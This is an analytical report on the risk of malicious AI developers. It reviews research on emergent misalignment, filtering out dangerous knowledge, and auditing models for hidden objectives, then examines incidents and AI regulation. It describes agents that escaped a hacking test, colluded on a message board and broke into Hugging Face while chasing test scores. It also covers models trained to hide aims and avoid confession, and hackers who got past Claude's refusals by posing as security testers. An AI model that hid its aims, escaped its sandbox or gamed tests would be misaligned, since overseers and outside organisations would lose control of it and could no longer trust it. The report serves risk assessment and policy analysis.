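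Broad hostility would also be a nuisance to most malicious developers. A dictator wants a system that obeys him and harms only his enemies, and people would soon notice a system that gave criminal advice to everybody. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* mentions earlier work in which no method perfectly confined the misalignment to the subject the model was trained on. Only a developer who wanted to kill everyone might accept a system that was hostile to everyone, and even that developer would have to hide the hostility.

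An indifferent developer could produce the same result by choosing training data carelessly, but the evidence from more realistic training is weaker. When Wang and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or the training made it slightly incoherent. A developer who notices the problem can also fix it with little extra training. In a model misaligned by training on insecure code, 200 good examples removed the misalignment completely.

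### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A few thousand examples can change a model's manner, but teaching it new knowledge takes more work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that had never learned dangerous biology would resist later attempts to teach it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One learned from unfiltered text, and the others from text without most of the passages related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

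O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of scientific text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted substantially, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps. One of those earlier safeguards quickly stopped working even when the model was trained on ordinary encyclopedia text. It had suppressed the model's knowledge without removing it, so almost any retraining could bring the knowledge back.

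A filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's handling of such information helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, but this didn't work and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests.

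The models were small, and the tests measured knowledge of harmless facts related to dangerous biology, not the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. OpenAI also reported a conflicting result. gpt-oss had about half as much biology-related text in its training as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, but after researchers removed both models' refusals, they did about equally well in biology. The most likely explanation is that gpt-oss was still trained on a lot of biology text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter caught. A bigger model may also need fewer examples to learn a fact. Neither team tested these explanations.

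Filtering, like other safeguards that a developer can leave out, helps only against people who start from somebody else's model. If these people can't easily teach that model what they need, they have to find another model or build one.

### The price of turning a model and of building one

How much an attacker has to spend depends mostly on what they want from the model:

| What the attacker wants | What the experiments suggest it takes |
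|---|---|
| A model that doesn't refuse | A free download, or a few hundred dollars of computing |
| A model that gives malicious answers to all sorts of questions | A few thousand bad examples |
| A model that is better at biology or hacking | Perhaps millions of dollars, for limited gains |
| Knowledge that the developer left out | More than 300 million tokens of further training, even for a small model |
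| An equally capable model built from scratch | No study has measured this |

The download is free because other people have already done the work and published the result. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot study of how AI models respond to terrorist misuse. The study found almost no guardrails on open-weight models that somebody had altered in this way. The estimate of a few hundred dollars comes from Kevin Esvelt's biology experiment, which Nielsen cited, and from Nexairi Mentis, which reports that the evaluators of Kimi K2.5 spent less than $500 on computing to demonstrate fine-tuning.

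Tse and colleagues reasonably object that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing and expertise to run and retrain, so the danger from them comes mainly from well-resourced groups, not from anybody with a laptop. But they also note that a single altered copy can spread to many users. If one skilled group spends $100,000 on an alteration and 1,000 others download it, the alteration costs $100 per download, although each user still has to pay for computers to run the model.

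*Deep Ignorance* gives the clearest comparison between turning a model and building it. Building each model took 550 billion tokens of training, while the longest attack took about 305 million. For a model of a fixed size, the computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens:

550 billion ÷ 305 million ≈ 1,800

Retraining the model took about 1/1,800 of the computing used to build it. The ratio would be different for other models, and the filtered models largely resisted this attack, but it shows why someone with little money would rather alter a finished model than build one.

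None of these researchers built a harmful system from scratch that was as capable as the leading ones. Doing so would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about as much as building a harmless system, because both need the same expensive training in language, facts and reasoning. Adding the harmful aim would cost little more, and leaving out the safety work would save some money. The experiments are therefore most relevant to a malicious developer who starts with a downloaded model. The cost of adding a harmful aim is unlikely to be much of an obstacle for the head of a rich laboratory, who has already paid for the training.

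### Could outsiders find a hidden aim?

The head of a laboratory would have more reason to fear discovery. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers, even by exploiting that system's flaws, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model outright was useless, but that sparse autoencoders could uncover hidden objectives.

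Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but one model and four teams are too few to show how often an audit would succeed. To run many more audits, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

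An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which tried a wide variety of prompts and had no access to the models' internals, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confession.

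Internals can still contain useful information. In one set of 16 investigations, the agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation only once by chatting, but eight times with a sparse autoencoder. More often the internal evidence was noisy, and the agent followed false leads or failed to see what a real clue meant. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

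Wang and colleagues had much more success examining model internals. Their "toxic persona" feature separated misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before the models' answers showed any problem. But they knew what kind of behaviour to look for and could compare each model with the original. Knowing what to look for also matters without access to internals. Lamerton and Roger built models with a hidden loyalty to one politician, and auditors who could only converse with the models found nothing unless they knew which politician it was. However, a check of the training data did suggest that something was wrong.

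A real auditor has a harder job than the agent in *AuditBench*, because every model in that benchmark had a hidden aim. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a hidden aim, and that an audit detects 58% of those models but wrongly flags 5% of the others (the 1 in 100 and the 5% are invented). A flagged model then has only about a 10% chance of having a hidden aim. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls from 1% to about 0.4%. Inspectors could use an audit of this quality to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to prove that a model was safe.

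### When the developer controls the evidence

All of these auditors received their models from researchers who wanted a fair test. A malicious developer could give inspectors a harmless version and secretly use a different one. The developer could also remove the incriminating examples from the training data before sharing it, which would defeat the check that worked best for Lamerton and Roger. Auditors would therefore probably succeed less often against a developer who was trying to deceive them, unless that developer made mistakes.

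The aims in these experiments may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues added each behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model, and they warn that this changes only a small part of its internals. A developer who controlled all of training could spread a hidden aim much more widely through the model. The developer would have years to test the model against every published detection method, while the agent in *AuditBench* had a fixed limit for each investigation.

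Experiments on today's models also cannot establish how well future models will hide an aim. A more capable model might be better at recognizing when it is under investigation, but investigators will also have better AI unless a malicious developer has a large lead over everyone else.

Once a model can be downloaded, people can fine-tune it at home, and its original developer cannot see who is using it or what they have changed. Auditors may therefore not know that an altered version exists until somebody uses it.

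## Recorded incidents sorted by the developer's intention

An altered or misdirected AI system usually attracts attention only after somebody does harm with it. Of six well-documented incidents since 2023, some resulted from a user's bad intentions and one apparently from those of somebody inside the developer. In the most serious incident, no human intended the harm. None of the six involved a malicious developer of a leading model.

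| Incident | Developer | User | The system's behaviour | Harm | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | OpenAI, which sold access to the model | Told it to destroy humanity, perhaps as a stunt | Looked up weapons and posted messages | Two tweets | Attempted misuse |
| WormGPT and its imitators, from 2023 | Makers of general models; some sellers may have retrained them for profit | Criminals | Writes deceptive messages and malicious code | Help with fraud and hacking | Misuse, or a self-serving developer if the seller retrained the model |
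| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic, which trained its model to refuse such work | A state-sponsored group | Did most of the hacking | A handful of successful intrusions | Misuse |
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI; somebody there changed Grok without permission, by xAI's account | Ordinary people | Raised "white genocide" in unrelated replies | False claims in public | Tampering by an insider |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI, which wanted a less inhibited chatbot | Ordinary people, some of them provoking it | Praised Hitler | Hate speech in public | Carelessness or indifference |
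| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | OpenAI, which wanted to measure hacking ability | OpenAI's own testers | Escaped from a test and attacked another company | Intrusion and stolen code | Temporary loss of control |

### Hostile users of other people's models

Only ChaosGPT had the open goal of killing everyone. In 2023 someone took Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model work through many steps towards a goal, and told it to destroy humanity, dominate the world and become immortal. The Decoder reports that it ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official interface and could browse the web, save files and run code. It researched nuclear weapons and tried to recruit other AI agents. When Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

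The person behind ChaosGPT didn't train a model, so this was misuse of an existing one, if it was serious at all. They posted the attempt on YouTube, which suggests they wanted attention more than they wanted to cause a catastrophe. A system's instructions can therefore state a far more hostile goal than the person who wrote them has. The attempt failed mostly because the model was weak, so its failure isn't very reassuring.

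People who sell chatbots to criminals are more serious, but they want money. The original WormGPT appeared on a hacking forum in June 2023. According to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*, a young Portuguese programmer made it with GPT-J, an open-source model. If he retrained GPT-J, he became a self-serving developer of the altered version.

Some later sellers didn't need to do that. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) traced two products sold under the WormGPT name to xAI's Grok and to Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. CyberScoop reports that sellers usually assemble such tools from open-source models and other software. The seller of Xanthorox, another such product, claimed that it was a custom-made AI, hosted privately. But Google concluded in February 2026 that such services rely on commercial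 models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* quotes Google's finding that Xanthorox ran on several companies' products, including Gemini.

So at least one seller advertised itself as a malicious developer when it was really an AI company's customer. Criminals are evidently somewhat attracted to an AI that no outside company controls, but this seller found it easier to pretend to have one than to build it. A company that discovers such a customer can close the account, but nobody can do that to a seller who has downloaded an open-weight model.

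Some state hackers also use commercial AI, although governments have far more money than these sellers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered the group using its model Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

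Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so the hackers pretended to be security professionals testing a client's defences. Claude made up some of its results, so the hackers had to check them. The incident was clearly misuse, because Anthropic tried to prevent the harm and the hackers got round its safeguard. This account comes from Anthropic and makes the company look vigilant, but it also includes the embarrassing admission that the deception worked long enough for the campaign to begin.

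A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the same method. The report covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe. Other users built surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents. Anyone who trained a model for such a system would be a malicious developer, though not a developer of a leading model.

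These cases can't show how common each kind of misuse is, because Anthropic, as quoted by WDBO, says it picked the most notable ones. They also involve only people who used Claude. A government that had trained its own model for espionage would not need Claude, so it would not appear in Anthropic's reports.

### The changes to Grok

A developer's employees can change a model that the public already uses. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other things. xAI said that somebody had altered Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's message. According to Gizmodo, xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 that morning and instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering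 for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI didn't say what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

If this explanation is right, xAI was the victim of sabotage by an insider. There is some reason to doubt this, because xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). SpaceDaily also reports that Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, and that Elon Musk had himself accused South African leaders of openly pushing for such a genocide. But a chatbot can be wrong about where its instructions came from, and Musk's opinions don't show that he knew of the change. An employee might have made it to please him or to embarrass him, and outsiders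 couldn't distinguish either case from an order from xAI's leadership.

In July Grok praised Hitler and endorsed violence against Jews. According to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), it repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Three explanations followed:

- Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to an instruction that xAI had added over the holiday weekend, which told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI soon removed it.
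- Musk said that Grok had been too willing to do what users asked, which let them manipulate it.
- xAI later blamed a software update that accidentally brought back old instructions. It was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

All three could be true, but they imply different amounts of blame. Reviving old code by accident is a mistake, whereas telling a chatbot to be less inhibited, two months after it had cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll, creates a foreseeable risk. The letter to Musk called xAI's failure to prevent the hate speech both reckless and antisemitic. The known facts support recklessness better than antisemitism, since xAI apologised and reversed the change, although an apology is easy to make.

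In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said this happened because language models learn from unfiltered online text and don't precisely understand their prompts. A short instruction can therefore produce behaviour that nobody at the developer chose, much as training on bad car advice did in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

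Rewriting a system prompt takes no new training and almost no money, so the cost of building a model doesn't stop someone who already works at its developer. People noticed both changes quickly because the results were so crude. A more careful person would make Grok slightly unfair about one subject, and only when users asked about it. xAI published its system prompts after the May incident, so outsiders can notice a suspicious instruction, but they would still miss a bias that came from training.

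### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, called ExploitGym, asks an AI agent to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks seldom gave up, and they tried increasingly risky ways to get a passing score.

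OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model drove most of the attack, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report adds that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

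METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and then took part, though a few declined. METR's evidence contradicts an earlier July report in Fortune (2026) that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not have considered this cheating.

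OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, and although it did not intend any of this, its choices contributed. It reviewed a training run that helped to produce the main model and found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their surroundings, and that the training had reinforced this behavior. The result was close to the indifferent machine that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents posting messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the damaged system and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the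 monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Critch and Russell's test of foresight is hard to apply when one team at a company has seen the message board but the managers who handle security incidents don't understand its importance. OpenAI's part seems to have been neglect. A company that learned the same facts today and carried on would have much less excuse.

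OpenAI has an interest in the finding that no human directed the attack. METR's investigation makes the finding more credible, because the investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. But they had only six days at OpenAI, relied on data the company supplied, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they call unreliable. They also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, which would be the main thing to investigate if anyone suspected a developer of deliberately training its agents to attack a rival.

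OpenAI could still stop the tests when it understood what was happening, so the incident was not a full loss of control. It was also not an isolated event. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

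### Why is there no malicious developer?

Six incidents are too few to prove that no leading developer has ever been malicious. If none has been, cost is part of the reason. A criminal who can rent Claude or download an open-weight model gains little by paying to train a new one. This reason doesn't apply to governments or the heads of rich laboratories, who can afford to train their own.

Very few people control the training of leading models, so there could be no malicious people among them even if malice isn't extremely rare. Suppose there are 50 of them, and 1% of people who reach such a position would use it for mass harm. There is then a 60% chance that none of the 50 would.

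The record is also short, and much of it comes from years when a malicious developer had little to gain by acting. The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe require AI that can replace soldiers and officials. Someone planning one would first build a successful company, win government contracts and behave well, so we should expect a clean record from that person as well as from an honest developer.

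Concealment is the hardest explanation of the missing cases to assess. Agents at OpenAI were misusing its systems from May, and its security staff did not grasp the full extent until July, although nobody at the company was trying to hide it. A small group that wanted to hide something could probably do so for at least as long, but a large project needs many employees, any of whom might talk. Cost and small numbers can explain the missing cases without concealment, but the incidents don't rule it out.

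#### What four clean years would prove

Suppose ten organisations have been able to build leading models for four years, or 40 developer-years in total, and no case of malice has come to light. The table takes the earlier model of rare attempts and applies it to discovered cases. It compares the chance of discovering no case in those four years with the chance of discovering at least one among ten developers in the next ten years.

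| Yearly chance per developer | Chance of no case in the first four years | Chance of a case in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 10% |
| 1% | 67% | 63% |
| 7% | 5% | 99.9% |

Four years without a known case make the 7% rate hard to believe, but they barely help distinguish between the other rates. Someone who initially thought 1% and 0.01% equally likely should now give 0.01% about a 60% chance of being right, or 52% if only one case in four ever came to light. However, a case will probably emerge within ten years if the rate is 1%, and almost certainly won't if it is 0.01%.

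The calculation also counts every case of malice equally, however much harm it does. Most cases would presumably do limited harm, and the most harmful might be the only one of its kind in a century. If a developer set out to kill everyone and succeeded, nobody would be left to record it.

Milder incidents are better evidence of what is possible. In the first half of 2025, xAI twice attributed Grok's behavior to people changing it without permission. Neither incident shows that anyone at a leading developer wants mass harm, but if xAI's explanations are true, one or two people could change a public system's output before their colleagues stopped them.

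Accidents are much more likely than malicious acts to reach the public record. A company that discloses an accident may get some credit for honesty, whereas a malicious developer who confessed could expect to lose the company and perhaps go to prison. METR's 44 incidents and the count of zero for malice therefore don't show that accidents are the only danger.

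## Rules on who may build advanced AI, tested against a bad developer

Much of what the public knows about accidents at AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Rules that also depend on developers being honest may work well against a careless developer but fail against a malicious one, so a useful test of each rule is whether it would still work if the developer lied. In December 2026, some of the existing rules were promises and others were legal duties with fines. The strictest proposals would control who may train a powerful model at all.

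### Promises

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks describing how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most risk management remains voluntary. A framework typically contains if-then commitments. For example, if a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, the company will add certain protections before releasing it.

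The company writes the framework, runs the tests and decides whether the conditions for acting have been met. It can also change what it has promised to do when they are. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made this change openly, and even a well-meaning company in a race has reasons to make it. A dishonest company could leave the pledge in place and ignore it.

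On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, made a joint promise called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of the year. They will aim to hold the first committee meetings by 31 January 2027.

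According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), no official body enforces the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". A malicious chief executive could sign it, choose an undemanding auditor and fill the committee with friends. The monitoring is also meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", so it might not cover a model that broke into a competitor's computers on its developer's orders, because the developer would expect the break-in.

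A broken promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive business practices, is investigating several leading AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Precise promises are more useful than grand ones in such an investigation. An investigator could show that a company never hired the auditor it claimed to have hired, but would struggle to prove that it had failed to benefit everyone.

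The US government also has a voluntary arrangement for examining models. Newsday (2026) reports that Trump signed an order in June under which officials can vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Testing a model lets officials rely less on the developer's word than reading about it would, but a developer with something to hide can decline to take part or submit a harmless version. The details of the arrangement are confidential, and in September a coalition of campaigners asked Trump to publish them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Exclusive access to the best AI is one of the risk factors for a coup, so a secret arrangement of this kind could help a bad president even if it guards against a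 bad company.

### Legal duties to disclose

Three American states have made some of these promises compulsory. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws effectively apply to any major developer in the world, because its models are available to users in those states.

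Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, a structure copied from New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

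These laws make lying an offence in itself. In Illinois, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. An indifferent developer who sincerely believed a model was safe, but never tested it, might meet the good-faith condition but not the reasonableness condition. The attorney general could then act without proving that anyone meant harm.

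A malicious developer could avoid much of the Illinois act by keeping its revenue low. A secret project with no customers has no revenue, so it needn't publish a framework or undergo an audit. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk still applies to it, but the act's main section on fines covers only large developers. A billionaire couldn't avoid the requirements just by putting the project in a new company, because the revenue test includes the revenue of businesses under common control. Investors who keep their other businesses separate from the project might be able to avoid them. The act doesn't cover government laboratories, because its definition of a developer includes only nongovernmental organisations and individuals.

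A deeper problem is that the act's definition of catastrophic risk is poorly suited to a coup by a developer, though it fits loss of control well. It covers a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, one that evades the control of its developer or user, and one that commits serious crimes or cyberattacks with "no meaningful human oversight". Robot soldiers that closely followed a chief executive's orders would be under human oversight and their developer's control, so a coup planned with them might never count as a catastrophic risk that the company had to assess. Murder and treason would still be crimes, but the police usually investigate them after they happen.

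The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. They apply regardless of the developer's revenue. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the law excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, and it mostly exempts research until a model reaches the market. European officials therefore have little power over a developer who plans to use a model privately.

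#### Could the American rules disappear?

Developers who dislike a rule can also legally try to have it removed, without deceiving anybody. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like the laws above. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had already created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court.

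An executive order can't repeal a state law. No federal statute had overridden the state rules by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. One of its authors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed making the bill a minimum standard that leaves stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author hadn't accepted the changes by 1 December.

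The industry reasonably complains that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, fears that a national law would freeze the rules while the technology changes. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of one such freeze (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A national minimum standard that states could exceed would cost companies more than a single rulebook, but it is safer against a bad developer, which would have to weaken the rules in Washington and in several states to escape them.

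### Outside inspection

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits of developers. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

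The developer still chooses the auditor and may stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. More importantly, the auditor only has to determine whether the developer wrote a framework on the required subjects and followed it. The act doesn't require anyone to search the model for a hidden aim. One required subject is protecting unreleased models from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders. This would help against a rogue engineer, but a change that the chief executive ordered would presumably be authorised.

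Even an auditor who searched for a hidden aim would often miss it, judging by the experiments in which an AI investigator that could only chat with a model succeeded about a third of the time. Audits are better at detecting false paperwork, because a developer who lies in one document has to keep other documents, computer logs and employees' memories consistent with the lie, and auditors are trained to look for inconsistencies.

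Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit, would work inside a company all year. They could notice that a test had been dropped from the schedule, or that a group of engineers had stopped talking at lunch, whereas an annual auditor sees only what is left at the time of the audit. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict what they see, as OpenAI did when METR agreed not to examine how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. A law that forced a bad developer to admit evaluators would also have to stop the company from dismissing them for asking awkward questions.

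### A false safety report

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue releases a model in Illinois and the European Union in March 2028. The company's own tests showed that the model could give expert help with a biological weapon, but the company published a report stating that the tests found no such ability.

| Who could discover the lie | When | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who saw the tests | Before the release or at any time after it | The employee knows what the report claims and dares to contradict it |
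| An outside researcher | Within weeks of the release | The researcher tests for the same ability, and the model doesn't conceal it |
| The EU's AI Office | At any time after the release | Officials ask for the test results or test the model themselves |
| The Illinois auditor | At the next annual audit, perhaps in early 2029 | The company hasn't destroyed or altered the results |
| The police | After an attack | They can connect the attack with the model |

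Of those on the list, only the employee could act before the release. Neither Illinois nor the EU approves models before release. The dangerous test result wouldn't trigger Illinois's 72-hour incident-reporting deadline either, because a critical safety incident there involves actual harm or a model that deceives its developer.

Only the attorney general of Illinois can sue under the act, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which the company earns in about 53 minutes. The fine for lying to the agency about who owns the company would be $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The EU could fine the company up to $300 million, about 11 days of revenue, and order it to withdraw the model from the European market.

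A self-serving developer might compare these fines with the profit it would lose by reporting honestly. If an honest report would delay the release and lose the company $100 million in profit, and the chance of discovery is 25%, the average fine for lying is at most $250,000 in Illinois and $75 million in the EU, so lying is more profitable in both places. For lying to be no more profitable than honesty, the fine would have to be at least $400 million at that chance of discovery, or the EU would have to catch at least one liar in three. Other consequences could matter more than the fine, such as a ban from the European market, lost customers, or a prosecution for misleading investors.

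An omnicidal developer doesn't care about any of these sums, since money is worthless to someone who expects to kill everybody. The same is largely true of a developer about to seize a government. Against either, the reports are useful only if somebody discovers the lie in time and can stop the work.

### Controlling who may start

Governments could instead check people before they build anything. The Illinois act takes a small step in this direction. From 2027 a large developer may not develop or operate a leading model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company and its main owners. If the company is private, the statement must name everybody who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. But the act only requires registration, and doesn't let officials turn away a developer because of who owns it.

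In Britain, nobody may take one of the most senior jobs at a bank until regulators have judged the person honest, competent and financially sound. A similar test for the heads of AI companies would exclude people with a record of fraud. It would do little against someone with a clean record and a secret ambition. But if a manager lied on the application, regulators could remove him for the lie without having to prove what he meant to do with the AI.

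Personality tests would screen for the ambition itself. Althaus and Baumann favour research into cheat-proof tests for malevolent traits. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for powerful jobs in AI, that 10 of them are psychopaths, and that a test catches 8 of the psychopaths but fails 5% of the other applicants. It would reject about 58 people, about 50 of them wrongly, and still admit two psychopaths. A board choosing among several good candidates might accept those errors. Using the test to bar people from a profession by law would be unjust, and a government could use it to declare its critics unfit.

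#### Counting chips

A developer can lie about its aims more easily than it can hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such reports would be most useful if chip sellers, data centres and electricity companies had to file their own, because a developer that wanted to hide a large training run would then have to persuade several other businesses to hide it too.

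The United States also restricts exports of its best chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the government decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

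Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, until the government issued an interim rule in November to close the loophole. Officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, over suspected smuggling. On 23 November they added it to a list of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. Congress is considering tighter controls, and Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

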